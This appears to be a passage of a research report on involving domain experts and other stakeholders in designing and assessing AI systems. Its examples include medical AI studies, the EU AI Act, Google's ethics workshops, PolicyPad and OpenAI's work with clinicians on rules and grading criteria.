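Users' priorities could also affect how an organisation assesses a finished system. The EU project THEMIS 5.0, which began in 2023, has worked on this with a hospital, a port and a news organisation. *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*, published by ATC, one of the project's technology partners, describes a chatbot called the Persona Analyser that establishes how users prioritise fairness, accuracy and robustness. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work on the project, explain that the tool expresses the result in words, for example that a researcher puts fairness above robustness. The project uses this description to align the assessment with the person's responsibilities.

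The published formula, however, does not include these priorities as weights. *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process* (Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues, 2025) calculates the overall assessment by multiplying a technical score by the result of a risk analysis. It lists user preferences among the information to collect at the start, so they can still influence which qualities a team using THEMIS measures.

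Users find it easier to express priorities in words than as numbers, but words leave out how strong those priorities are. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.6 for robustness, while system B scores 0.8 and 0.9. One user gives fairness a weight of 60% and robustness 40%, and another gives them 80% and 20%. Both users put fairness above robustness, but the weighted average favours B for the first user (0.84 to 0.78) and A for the second (0.84 to 0.82).

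Asking for exact weights might not help much. ATC reports that non-technical users often struggle to understand the trade-offs and can't set priorities with confidence. Priorities can also depend on who is asked. Fikardos and colleagues worked with four representatives of the three organisations and report that the port was most interested in fairness and explainability. Ruston McAleer and Borotis draw on the project's wider work with users and write that port operators emphasised robustness.

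## Can experts' attitudes settle what makes a system trustworthy?

If every stroke physician in a country answered a survey honestly and 90% wanted the tool to explain its predictions, we would know what the profession wants, but not whether a tool with explanations should be relied on or whether a hospital should refuse one without them. There are four main reasons to doubt that experts' attitudes can settle such questions: people sometimes trust bad systems, wanting something doesn't make it right, professionals have interests of their own, and AI systems also affect people who are not experts. Each objection has a good reply, but none of the replies shows that the experts' opinion should be final.

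### Trusting a bad system and distrusting a good one

A person's trust in a system can change without any change in the system's trustworthiness, and vice versa. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* similarly distinguishes acceptance from acceptability. People accept phones that track their location, but this does not make the tracking acceptable. Experts can also misjudge a system. In the Berlin test on kidney rejection, physicians did not follow half of the AI's correct warnings.

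More information doesn't reliably correct such mistakes. Transparency sometimes reduces trust, but *Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of research on trust in healthcare AI, also cites a paper that found a lack of information caused distrust. Both findings could be right, because people may lose trust when details reveal a weakness, or suspect one when they are told too little.

People can also have good reasons to distrust a system that works well. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that distrust is healthy when relying on a system conflicts with a person's autonomy or justified interests. For example, a nurse might agree that a scheduling program is accurate but distrust it because the hospital also uses it to monitor her. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* takes up the philosopher Scheman's idea that it can be rational to distrust what appears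 trustworthy. Groups that have suffered from bias may doubt credentials that satisfy others. Amugongo and colleagues likewise regard mistrust as a legitimate response to injustice, not a fault for developers to correct.

A defender of expert interviews can reply that trust is evidence about a system, and that researchers can test how good that evidence is. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no predictions for 100 past cases and gets 80 right. Two doctors decide when to follow it.

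| Invented example | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 78 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All predictions followed | 95 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 90 |

Doctor A would probably report more trust in a survey, but Doctor B makes nine more correct decisions because she recognises most of the tool's errors. Developers should ask her how she spots them, since her reasons probably point to a real weakness in the tool. This test only works for questions whose answers researchers can look up later, so it can't show whether the nurse is right to object to the monitoring.

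### From "physicians want it" to "the system must provide it"

Experts' support for something doesn't make it right, even when they are well informed. *Empirical research in medical ethics* (Salloch, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2012) criticises "cryptonormative" studies, which draw moral conclusions from data without stating the moral assumption that connects them. One example is a survey of French hospital nurses, of whom 48% supported legalising euthanasia and 29% supported legalising physician-assisted suicide. Nurses with training in palliative care were less likely to support assisted suicide. The survey report recommended better training, which Salloch and colleagues also consider important. But when the recommendation follows that finding, it can suggest that lower support for legalisation would be good, which the study had not argued.

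Studies of AI can make the same mistake:

- Physicians want the system to explain its predictions.
- Therefore, the system must explain its predictions.

The missing premise is that a system must provide whatever physicians want. Few people would defend this premise if it were stated, because a physician might want the software to delete every warning he ignored. A better premise is that a system must give physicians what they need to inform their patients, unless there is a stronger reason not to. The argument then also requires evidence that physicians need explanations for this purpose, and that the explanations don't take too much time or reduce accuracy too much. Interviews can provide some of this evidence, but the duty to inform patients comes from medical ethics. The Berlin researchers added a premise of this kind when they appealed to shared decision-making.

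Empirical bioethics, which combines moral argument with research on what people do and think, tries to supply such premises openly. In one of two models that Salloch and colleagues describe, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher divides the work into four tasks: analysing the moral concepts and arguments people use, criticising them, constructing norms for the setting, and finding out how to put those norms into practice. For the stroke tool, interviews might show that "explanation" means a confidence figure to some physicians and a medical reason to others. Researchers would then examine the arguments for each, decide what explanation the tool should give and to whom, and work out how to provide it in an emergency.

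In the other model, by Leget and colleagues, ethicists and social scientists study the same practice together and criticise each other's work. The ethicist questions the vocabulary that people in the practice use, and the social scientist looks for untested factual assumptions in the moral theories. When Salloch and colleagues wrote, no one had tested either model in an actual study.

Another method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their considered judgements until they fit together. Suppose a team starts with the principle that physicians should always form their own view before they see a prediction. This fits the judgement that junior doctors need practice, but not the judgement that nobody should delay treating a stroke patient who is losing brain tissue. The team could limit the principle to situations in which there is time. It would then test the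 new version on other cases, such as an exhausted senior physician at four in the morning, and revise it again if necessary. Sometimes the team should keep the principle and give up a judgement instead. For example, a physician might realise that she objected to a second opinion from software mostly because it irritated her.

The result is a requirement with reasons that other people can examine. But the result depends on whose judgements the team starts with, and people who share a prejudice can reach an equilibrium that includes it. Van Thiel and van Delden want to include the intuitions of people who work in a practice, because they think such people usually have moral wisdom about it. Musschenga (2009) disagrees in *Empirical ethics and the special status of the practitioner's judgements*, arguing that moral skill does not develop automatically along with medical skill, so researchers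 should consult only those health professionals who are moral exemplars. But researchers would then need a moral standard to recognise an exemplar.

Musschenga also considers a defence based on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that only competent practitioners can fully recognise the goods internal to a practice, such as the strategic imagination that chess demands. Musschenga replies that medicine resembles other kinds of caring, which most people know, and that outside influence has also changed its morality. This reply seems right about medicine's broad aims but is less convincing about details, such as what a patient loses when a consultation becomes a discussion of a risk score.

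Bioethics researchers disagree about whether empirical research can be used to draw moral recommendations. In *The use of empirical research in bioethics*, a survey of 200 researchers in twelve European countries, 78% considered empirical research valuable for moral analysis, but only 28.5% thought there were clear methods for combining the two. All 25 researchers interviewed for *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* accepted using such research to identify ethical issues in practice, but only 16 accepted using it to draw moral recommendations.

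### Facts, preferences and moral judgements

A single remark in an interview can contain a fact about the work, a preference and a moral judgement, and each needs a different check. For example, a neurologist might say, "Nobody has time to read an explanation in an emergency, so I'd rather see a colour, and the family doesn't need to know that software was involved."

| Part of the invented remark | What it is | How to check it |
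|---|---|---|
| Nobody has time to read an explanation | A claim about the work | Observe emergencies, time the reading, and ask colleagues and nurses |
| A colour would be better | A preference | Let physicians work with both versions and see which they choose |
| The family doesn't need to know | A moral judgement | Ask for the reason, apply it to similar cases, and discuss it with families |

Experts can be wrong about facts in their own field. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2023) reports that specialists often interpret the same recording of a baby's heart rate during labour differently, and sometimes contradict their own earlier reading. A team that based its software on one specialist's readings could reproduce that person's mistakes.

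People usually know their own preferences best, but they may change their minds after using a system and seeing its drawbacks. They may also prefer a version that makes their decisions worse, so a test should record how well they decide with each version as well as which version they prefer.

Moral judgements are the hardest to check, because neither a database nor a majority can show that one is correct, and they can also be unstable. *How stable are moral judgements*, a study of Norwegian doctors, asked whether patients who are responsible for their illness should have lower priority for treatment. It notes that people are less likely to hold stable views on moral questions, because there are often good arguments on both sides. Survey wording and current public debates can also influence their answers. Researchers can test a judgement's stability by asking the same question in different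 words or some months later. If the judgement stays the same, it is probably a considered one, although it could still be wrong.

Attitudes can improve a moral argument even if they don't decide it. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* summarises an argument for including the public because people's views can reveal new moral problems, test a moral argument's assumptions about how people behave, and point out the consequences of a policy. The neurologist may be wrong about what families should know, but the developers can learn from her remark that they have to decide what families should know.

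### Professional interests

Musschenga imagines a patient with advanced lung cancer whose oncologist invites her to join a drug trial that he runs. She would be wise to also ask her general practitioner, who understands medical trials but has nothing to gain from this one. Developers who ask only physicians how much power a tool should leave to physicians are like a patient who consults only the oncologist. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* warns that public opinions about research on human tissue may reflect serious moral thought, but also misunderstanding, bias or selfishness. Professional opinions may reflect any of these too.

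Such interests have come up in several projects. Dermatologists said that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to remove harmless moles, and participants in the VALIDATE workshops named lawsuit prevention as an issue. For *Bridging perspectives*, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in Oulu, Finland. One doctor was open to a new division of work but said that some colleagues were "protective" of their role. Another had no interest in helping companies because the hospitals that help develop the tools get no share of the benefits.

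Still, an expert's interest in a claim is a reason to check it rather than dismiss it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may be right that the software misses infections. A rule that doctors can override the software preserves their status, but it also protects a patient whose blood test is misleading. To separate doctors' interests from patients', a team can ask what a requirement would do for patients if doctors gained nothing from it. Suppose doctors oppose keeping a log of overridden warnings because a court might see it. An injured patient might need that log to obtain redress. The team should then give the doctors' opposition less weight than their evidence, for example that filling in the log takes ten minutes per patient.

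Excluding everyone with an interest would also leave few people to ask. Developers want to sell their product and hospitals want to save money. In Oulu, one AI expert said that clinicians care about proof that a tool works as promised, not about whether they can interpret it. This view is convenient for a developer, since explanations take work. All four doctors said they needed to understand how a system reaches its decisions. Yet the expert could be right that a good trial would help patients more than explanations would. A team can learn more from people with opposing interests than from searching for neutral ones, as long as it records what each has to gain.

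### Where patients, clinicians and AI experts differ

Even if experts had no interests of their own, a system would also affect other people. Three recent studies that compare the views of different groups or add those of patients show several disagreements that a project could miss by asking only one profession.

In Oulu, the AI experts generally did not see data as a major problem in their work with healthcare providers. Two of the doctors had doubts about training data: one wanted every model tested on local patients, and the other said that AI tools never perform as well in practice as advertised. All five AI experts saw a lack of understanding between the professions, while two of the doctors saw no such lack. The study had only nine interviewees, most of the doctors answered by email, and there were no follow-up questions, so it can identify possible disagreements but not how common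 they are.

*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* reports on workshops with 11 people with Parkinson's disease in March 2024 and six clinicians that November. Patients and clinicians met separately, and three technical experts and one ethics expert joined both groups. One patient expected AI to make diagnosis fairer because they thought an algorithm has no prejudice. A technical expert at the same workshop mentioned American healthcare software that had shown racial bias. The clinicians said bias can also arise because they don't have time to ask about every symptom, which leaves records incomplete, and because some physical tests give different results from one examination to the next.

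The groups agreed that a person should oversee the AI, but for different reasons. Patients found it reassuring that someone would supervise the decision. Clinicians were concerned with responsibility, and one compared AI to a CT scanner, which nobody blames when a doctor misreads the image. Another said that AI should be accountable only if an employer imposes it on doctors. Holding an AI accountable would do little for an injured patient, who needs a person or company to answer for the harm.

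Both groups worried about predictions of Parkinson's disease. One patient feared that telling someone they had a 75% risk could be fatal, and one clinician asked what good the news would do if nothing could change the outcome. But all 11 patients already had the disease, and nobody in the workshops represented healthy people who might want to know their risk so they can plan their lives. The patients were very active in the discussions, while the technical and ethics experts spoke less. Participants had to speak English and know the basics of AI, so the patients may have been unusually well informed.

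Sassi and colleagues did their 36 interviews with kidney transplant patients by telephone, and a support person took part in 21 of them. The patients had joined a study of software that predicts the loss of the kidney.

| View | Number of interviews (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Trusts the physician more than the AI with final treatment decisions | 30 |
| Trusts the AI more | 0 |
| Wants more transparency about how the AI produces recommendations | 31 |
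| Feels a lack of knowledge about the system | 31 |
| Worries about a lack of "human touch" | 29 |
| Fears less personalised treatment | 28 |
| Wants the AI included in shared decision-making | 22 |

These patients largely agreed with the Berlin physicians that the doctor should decide. Some also wanted things that a physician might not think of. One support person wanted the patient and the doctor to look at the same screen, so that both could see which data the AI had. A 38-year-old woman wanted someone to ask whether she had understood and agreed, but did not expect anyone to do so. The physicians had regarded explaining the results as their job, and her doubt is a good reason to check whether they do it.

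The fears about "human touch" are harder to turn into requirements for this system because the interviewer asked open questions and people often talked about AI in general. They linked communication problems more to AI that talks to patients than to software that calculates a risk in the background. If the hospital is introducing a risk score, a patient's fear of chatbots is real but concerns a different product. The table also doesn't separate the patients' views from those of their support persons, who more often stressed the practical benefits of background predictions.

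Most of these patients said they lacked knowledge and trusted their physician. This is the strongest argument for relying on experts even though a system also affects other people, and it supports leaving treatment decisions to physicians who consult their patients. But trusting a physician to choose a drug is different from letting physicians decide what patients may learn about the software. Patients can say whether an explanation made sense to them without understanding machine learning. Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed 17 people in England who were pregnant or had recently given birth about AI that interprets a baby's heart rate during labour. The participants trusted public institutions more than private companies to develop it and wanted the data to represent all groups of the population. An obstetrician asked about the accuracy of the readings might never mention who owns the software.

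Asking more groups gives developers a fuller list of concerns and more disagreements to resolve. A voting rule can combine the answers, but it can't correct a false belief about prejudice or determine what a patient has a right to know.

### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

Some philosophers, including Mark Ryan in *In AI We Trust*, think the question rests on a mistake, because machines can be reliable but not trustworthy. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts Ryan's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him as long as the law is enforced, but they would be unwise to trust him, because trust concerns a person's motives. On this view, nobody can trust an AI system in the full sense, because it has no motives of the right kind.

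The article *Trustworthy AI*, which discusses the EU guidelines, presents the problem as a dilemma. If trust requires goodwill, trustworthy AI is an incoherent goal. The philosopher Thi Nguyen instead describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like a climber's towards a rope. People could trust AI in this sense, but encouraging them to do so would be irresponsible, because those who deploy or regulate AI must keep checking it.

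The article argues that a good record alone doesn't make a system trustworthy. In its example, an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI that is right in 990 disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. The AI makes 10 errors to the oncologist's 50, but it would do more harm overall if its average error were more than five times as harmful. These counts don't show what kinds of errors each makes, and an AI can make errors that no person would. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The photograph was altered on purpose, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen in a clinic. Domain experts can help to find out, because they can recognise when a mistake is absurd and not just wrong.

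Defenders of the term have several answers. Dlugatch and colleagues agree that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but they take "trustworthy AI" to refer indirectly to the people and processes behind a system, and they read the EU guidelines this way. *Trusting as a Moral Act*, a thesis from the University of Tübingen, goes further, arguing that trust, as a relationship grounded in moral responsibility, can extend to AI systems themselves. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, asks which concept of trust would serve us best. He wants one that distinguishes trust from reliance, has explanatory value, fits people's emotional reactions and makes sense of distrust.

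The indirect reading is the most useful for developers, but it can be confusing. *Trustworthy AI* objects that the EU guidelines switch between the technology and the institutions around it, and compares this to confusing trust in a prison system with trust in a prisoner. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* notes that people who call a technology trustworthy may mean that it works, that a responsible person operates it, or that it makes the public feel confident. A company could achieve the last through advertising. Reinhardt (2023), in *Trust in AI Ethics*, complains that the field has so overloaded trustworthiness that it has become a buzzword nobody can put into practice.

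In *A Leap of Faith*, Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021) argue that both supporters and critics of trustworthy AI misunderstand trust. In their view, people grant trust through a leap of faith, so it is fragile and no formula can produce it. They also value distrust, because it lets people do without a technology, limit its power and keep meaningful control over it. If they are right, a team could meet all seven EU requirements and still not be entitled to anyone's trust. A physician who helped design a tool and then declines to use it may be exercising the control that the guidelines are meant to protect.

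In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues also place people at the centre. They draw on a 2022 workshop with 14 academic experts and conclude that trustworthiness is a process involving people and institutions, not a feature of a tool. This helpfully corrects the idea that engineers can install trustworthiness, but good relationships can't make up for a model that misses half of the infections.

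Much of the dispute is about words. Ryan could accept that a hospital should test a system's reliability and examine the company behind it, and a defender of the term could accept that software has no goodwill. If trustworthiness covers both the system and those responsible for it, experts who have used a tool can provide evidence mainly about the system. A kidney specialist can say which predictions looked wrong, but she can't tell from the screen whether the supplier will report faults, keep the model up to date or compensate a patient harmed by an error nobody could have foreseen. To find that out, a hospital has to read the contract and look at how the supplier has behaved before.

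## How do AI companies involve domain experts and other stakeholders?

Companies that supply AI to hospitals often consult people outside their development teams, as software companies have done for decades. But they mostly consult people who will buy or use the product, usually after deciding what to build.

### What the guidance hopes for and what companies do

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares published guidance on involving stakeholders with commercial practice. The researchers analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and charities, and left out guidance written by companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one system each person had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

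The guidance named five benefits. Kallina and colleagues estimated how much current practice contributes to each.

| Hoped-for benefit | Organisations that name it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people gain power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
| Developers understand the setting better | 26 | Medium, but for few groups |
| Developers foresee more risks | 22 | Medium, but for few groups |
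| The public understands and trusts AI more | 16 | Very low |
| Outsiders can examine and monitor systems | 15 | Low, and for few groups |

Survey respondents mostly gave commercial reasons for involving stakeholders. Of the respondents, 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system more say. Legal requirements were a reason for 28%, who ranked them second in importance. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024), 34 practitioners explained why they cared about trustworthy AI. They agreed most on two reasons, avoiding breaking the law and improving quality.

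Of the projects, 58% involved typical users and 23% involved domain experts. While 32% of respondents said that their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Kallina and colleagues found no sign that developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. Only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test could have missed a moderate link, but many affected groups had no part in the work.

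Companies also tended to involve outsiders late, to try out a prototype or test how easy the product was to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. Three had used outside opinions to check a purpose that management had already set. A nurse brought in to test a scheduling program, for example, can report that a button is hard to find, but by then it is too late for her to question whether software should schedule nurses.

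Kallina and colleagues attribute the mismatch to companies' incentives. Standard software development methods involve customers and users because this makes the product more valuable to them. A company may lose a contract if a physician dislikes its tool, but a patient who never sees the software has no such influence. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders want can conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it can contradict what managers or colleagues already believe. One interviewee had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation. This interviewee also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

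The percentages are rough. Most respondents came from an online panel with no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on people's own descriptions of their experience. The sample was mostly male and British. It also covered many industries, so the percentages may hide fields, such as medicine, where developers work more closely with experts. Kallina and colleagues suspect that practice is worse outside the sample, because their invitation probably attracted people interested in the subject.

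### What the EU AI Act requires

Since companies take legal duties seriously, Kallina and colleagues propose that they also be legally required to report, at the very start of a project, how they agreed on the system's purpose with the affected communities.

The EU AI Act does not require companies to involve stakeholders in designing AI systems. Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct, which can include promoting stakeholders' participation in design (text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recital 165 says that companies "should also be encouraged" to involve relevant stakeholders, such as trade unions, consumer organisations and researchers (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), but recitals only explain a law and do not create duties.

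The Act does require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The design is finished by then, so this requirement gives workers no say in it. Providers also have good reason to consult experts, because they must manage risks and make human oversight possible, but they decide whom to ask and how.

The European Union's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the other main changes clarify the powers of supervisory authorities and how the rules apply. Stakeholder participation in design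 remains voluntary.

### Ethics workshops for Google's engineers

A company can also try to get its own engineers to think about other people's interests. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) describe more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops that they ran at Google between 2019 and 2025 for about 1,000 participants. All seven authors work or have worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and three own shares in Google's parent company as part of their pay.

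Teams volunteer for the workshops, which last one or two days. Beforehand, a facilitator talks to the person who requested the workshop about the project, the team and what they hope to achieve. The workshop then has three phases:

1. **Reflect.** The facilitators present a story in which the team's technology causes ethical problems in the future. Participants play users, affected communities, regulators or people who want to misuse the product, and describe how it looks to them.
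2. **Articulate.** The team discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what the team is responsible for and what it does not know. Facilitators introduce concepts such as fairness or dignity where they help.
3. **Action.** The team writes down commitments, such as an investigation or a design change, and adds them to its ordinary planning documents.

Lange and colleagues studied how these workshops fail, using notes, worksheets, interviews and the lead author's observations of ten workshops. They list 24 kinds of failure and trace them to a lack of "epistemic trust", which they divide into five parts. Engineers lack this trust when they do not find the workshop, its facilitators or its content credible enough to engage with.

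| What the engineers need to feel | How it can fail | What Lange and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| The subject concerns their work (relevance) | The story is set so far in the future that they don't recognise their product | Base the story on the actual project |
| Everyone can speak (inclusivity) | A manager posts his opinion in the chat while the others are supposed to be thinking | Collect written answers first and invite junior staff by name |
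| The ethical questions are theirs to answer (agency) | They reply, "that's a policy decision" | Direct them to what they can influence |
| The facilitators are competent (authority) | A facilitator misdescribes the system and people withdraw | Pair facilitators with different expertise |
| Ethics supports their goals (alignment) | The discussion ends without any commitments | Write commitments into project plans |

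Some remedies make other failures more likely. Calling on quiet people can produce short, reluctant answers. A facilitator who knows the technology well may be credible but too quick to accept the engineers' view of the problem. A team that learns to see ethics as good for the product may stop asking whether it should build the product at all. Lange and colleagues also recommend agreeing on goals in advance, explaining why the exercise uses role-play, and presenting challenges as shared inquiry.

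The problem with the manager resembles one in a VALIDATE team, and the recommendations are sensible, but Lange and colleagues call them hypotheses. They did not measure whether the workshops changed any products, have little evidence on long-term effects, and could not study teams that never signed up. In one case, a restructuring changed the project soon after the workshop, and the team eventually shelved its commitments. A presentation and an internal website survived. Lange and colleagues count this as a partial success, though a sceptic could object that neither commits anyone to anything.

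In the workshops, the engineers also play the roles of the people affected. An engineer playing a patient may notice that the product looks different to a patient, but he lacks the knowledge that only patients have. The melanoma team, by contrast, learned about overdiagnosis because experts who worried about it were in the meeting. The workshops are therefore better seen as preparation for co-creation than as a form of it.

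### Experts who write rules for a chatbot

Co-creation has to change when the product is a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. People can ask such a model about almost anything, so experts cannot go through its functions one by one. Instead, they can write rules for its behaviour, examples of good answers, or criteria for grading answers. Companies publish some of their rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Developers train models on these rules or give the rules to the people who test and rate the models' answers.

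Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyPad*, observed how OpenAI worked with nine American mental health experts from January to April 2024. In 19 online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes, the experts sorted examples of what users might ask, then drafted rules for the model's answers and voted on them. They suggested, for instance, that the model ask how severe a person's dark thoughts are, how long they have lasted and who can offer support.

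The experts had no model that followed their rules, so they could not see the rules' effects. One pointed out that a seemingly good rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". They also spent a lot of time on the wording of labels. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the experts, and OpenAI or one of its collaborators set the agenda for each meeting. Feng and colleagues track the rules only as far as the draft, so their study does not show how many rules influenced ChatGPT.

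They then built PolicyPad to give experts the missing feedback. Several people write rules in a shared document, and each can test a language model that follows the current version. The group can also correct one of the model's answers, and another model then proposes a rule that would have produced the corrected answer.

Ten mental health experts and 12 legal experts tried PolicyPad in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with it and 25 minutes with a simpler editor that also let them chat with the model. One task was about the model's tone and the other about firm limits on its behaviour. The researchers varied which task and which tool came first.

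Feng and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and principles from earlier workshops with lawyers.

| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written (calculated from the percentages) | about 77 | about 55 |
| Rules that were new | 40 (51.9%) | 10 (18.2%) |
| Average agreement by another group of experts (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 |

Many of the new rules were about when to send people to a professional. One legal group wanted the model to answer questions about what a person can do but refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted it to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer, because laws vary by place. A mental health group wanted it to warn users early that the conversation is not confidential.

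The new rules weren't necessarily better, since the other experts did not rate the PolicyPad rules higher. Novelty was also hard to judge. A language model first removed rules that seemed familiar, and two members of the research team then judged the rest. Their agreement was only 0.41 (kappa) before they discussed their differences. The software may also have contributed to the results, because the experts accepted every rule it suggested. One participant said the suggestions helped to put thoughts into words, while another liked them even when they weren't quite right. A company that uses such a tool should record which rules the experts wrote and which the software suggested and they approved.

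Mental health experts disagreed about whether the model should act like a therapist, and legal experts about whether it should suggest what a user could do next. Two legal groups doubted that lawyers' professional rules should apply to software. But within the groups, participants rarely challenged one another. Feng et al. suggest that participants wanted to be polite to new colleagues, so the agreement in a finished set of rules may partly reflect politeness.

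### Experts who write criteria for an AI grader

Developers need to check whether the model follows the rules. Experts do not have time to read thousands of answers, so developers often have another language model grade them, using the experts' criteria for a good answer.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of such a project in the summer of 2025. At an American university, one researcher joined a team of three developers who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts came from the university's teaching centre. Companies that use experts in this way face the same practical problems, but they seldom let a researcher watch.

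The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations, but gave up on this because lecturers sometimes come to the centre in difficulty and rely on its confidentiality. They staged a few conversations, which took too long to clean up, and then built a program that simulated a lecturer with a problem. Eighteen experts answered it in writing, producing more than 130 dialogues. These were still too few to train a model, so the developers generated 1,000 artificial dialogues that imitated the experts' answers. They had no time to check these artificial dialogues before using them.

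The developers also drafted grading criteria from advice they found online, but these were too general. They invited experts to three 90-minute workshops, two per workshop. The experts edited the draft, compared the AI grader's scores with their own opinions, and tried the chatbot. Several found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria, not the chatbot. The experts made only minor edits, and they could not change a criterion and immediately see the new score. One suggested such a live test, which PolicyPad offers for rules.

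Finally, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, to compare their ratings with the AI grader's. The experts found this tedious, so the developers took over, confident that they now knew how an expert would judge. They adjusted the grader's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. This saved time, but agreement with the developers' ratings shows only that the grader's ratings match what the developers think an expert would say.

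The developers also decided which criteria mattered. If both models they were comparing scored nearly perfectly on a criterion, they considered dropping it. That is reasonable for choosing between two models but risky for deciding whether either is safe to use. A criterion such as "never reveals what another lecturer said in confidence" should stay even if every model passes today, because the next version might fail.

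The experts were glad to help but had reservations. One said they gave the program "all my tips and tricks" and joked that it was there to take the job. They trusted the project because colleagues ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their work will be used for training, testing or a finished product, and letting them review artificial data based on it.

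### What OpenAI asks of clinicians

OpenAI has used expert-written criteria on a far larger scale in HealthBench, a test of medical answers that it published in May 2025. A group of 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

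Physicians who set the points for grading answers make a value judgement as well as a medical one. In an invented example, a user describes a neighbour who has collapsed. An answer can earn 10 points for urging the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking whether the neighbour is breathing, and lose 3 for unexplained medical terms. An answer that urges the call but uses such terms and doesn't ask about breathing scores 7 out of 15, or 47%. If the question about breathing were worth 2 points instead, the same answer would score 7 out of 12, or 58%.

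In October 2025, OpenAI reported on its work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The experts wrote ideal answers, advised the company and rated answers from different models. Clinicians reviewed over 1,800 answers to people in serious situations, such as those with thoughts of suicide or signs of psychosis. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

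The clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of the answers at random, they would agree on 58%. Agreement of 74% would then give a kappa of about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may reflect carelessness, but experienced therapists also differ on how to respond to a desperate person. If a company trains a model on the average of their ratings, it settles these differences without anyone discussing them.

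The clinicians decided what a good answer looks like, while OpenAI decided which situations to study, how to use the ratings in training, how many bad answers were acceptable, and when to release the model. OpenAI published the HealthBench criteria, so outsiders can examine them, but they can't see which advice the company turned down.

Virologists and national security specialists have also worked with leading developers on tests for biological and chemical dangers, according to Feng and colleagues. They found that companies regularly have outside experts test models before release but have documented little about experts' part in writing the rules.

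### Editors who set limits for an encyclopedia

An organisation that builds on someone else's model has a different task, because the model already has default behaviours. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that wanted a chatbot based on its articles. Before the workshops, the project team had decided that the chatbot should rely on these articles, decline questions outside their scope and prefer the most relevant material.

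Four senior editors attended a first workshop in late 2025. They worried about outdated articles and a style that was too academic for young readers, but could not say precisely what style they wanted. For the second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers therefore had four editors, three of them from the first group, each correct three of 20 real answers from a prototype. One answer about a form of neurodivergence was accurate but so short that it could have reinforced prejudice. Another responded to a question about train times with the history of the stations before explaining that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask.

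The researchers also showed the editors four answers deliberately written in the wrong style. One used very plain language, one told a story, one spoke to schoolchildren as a friend, and one sounded like social media, with emojis. The editors thought the amount of information was right but disliked the tone, and could now explain why. They did not want the chatbot to address readers directly, guess what they knew or use figurative language. One editor said it was fine if readers of an encyclopedia had to do some work.

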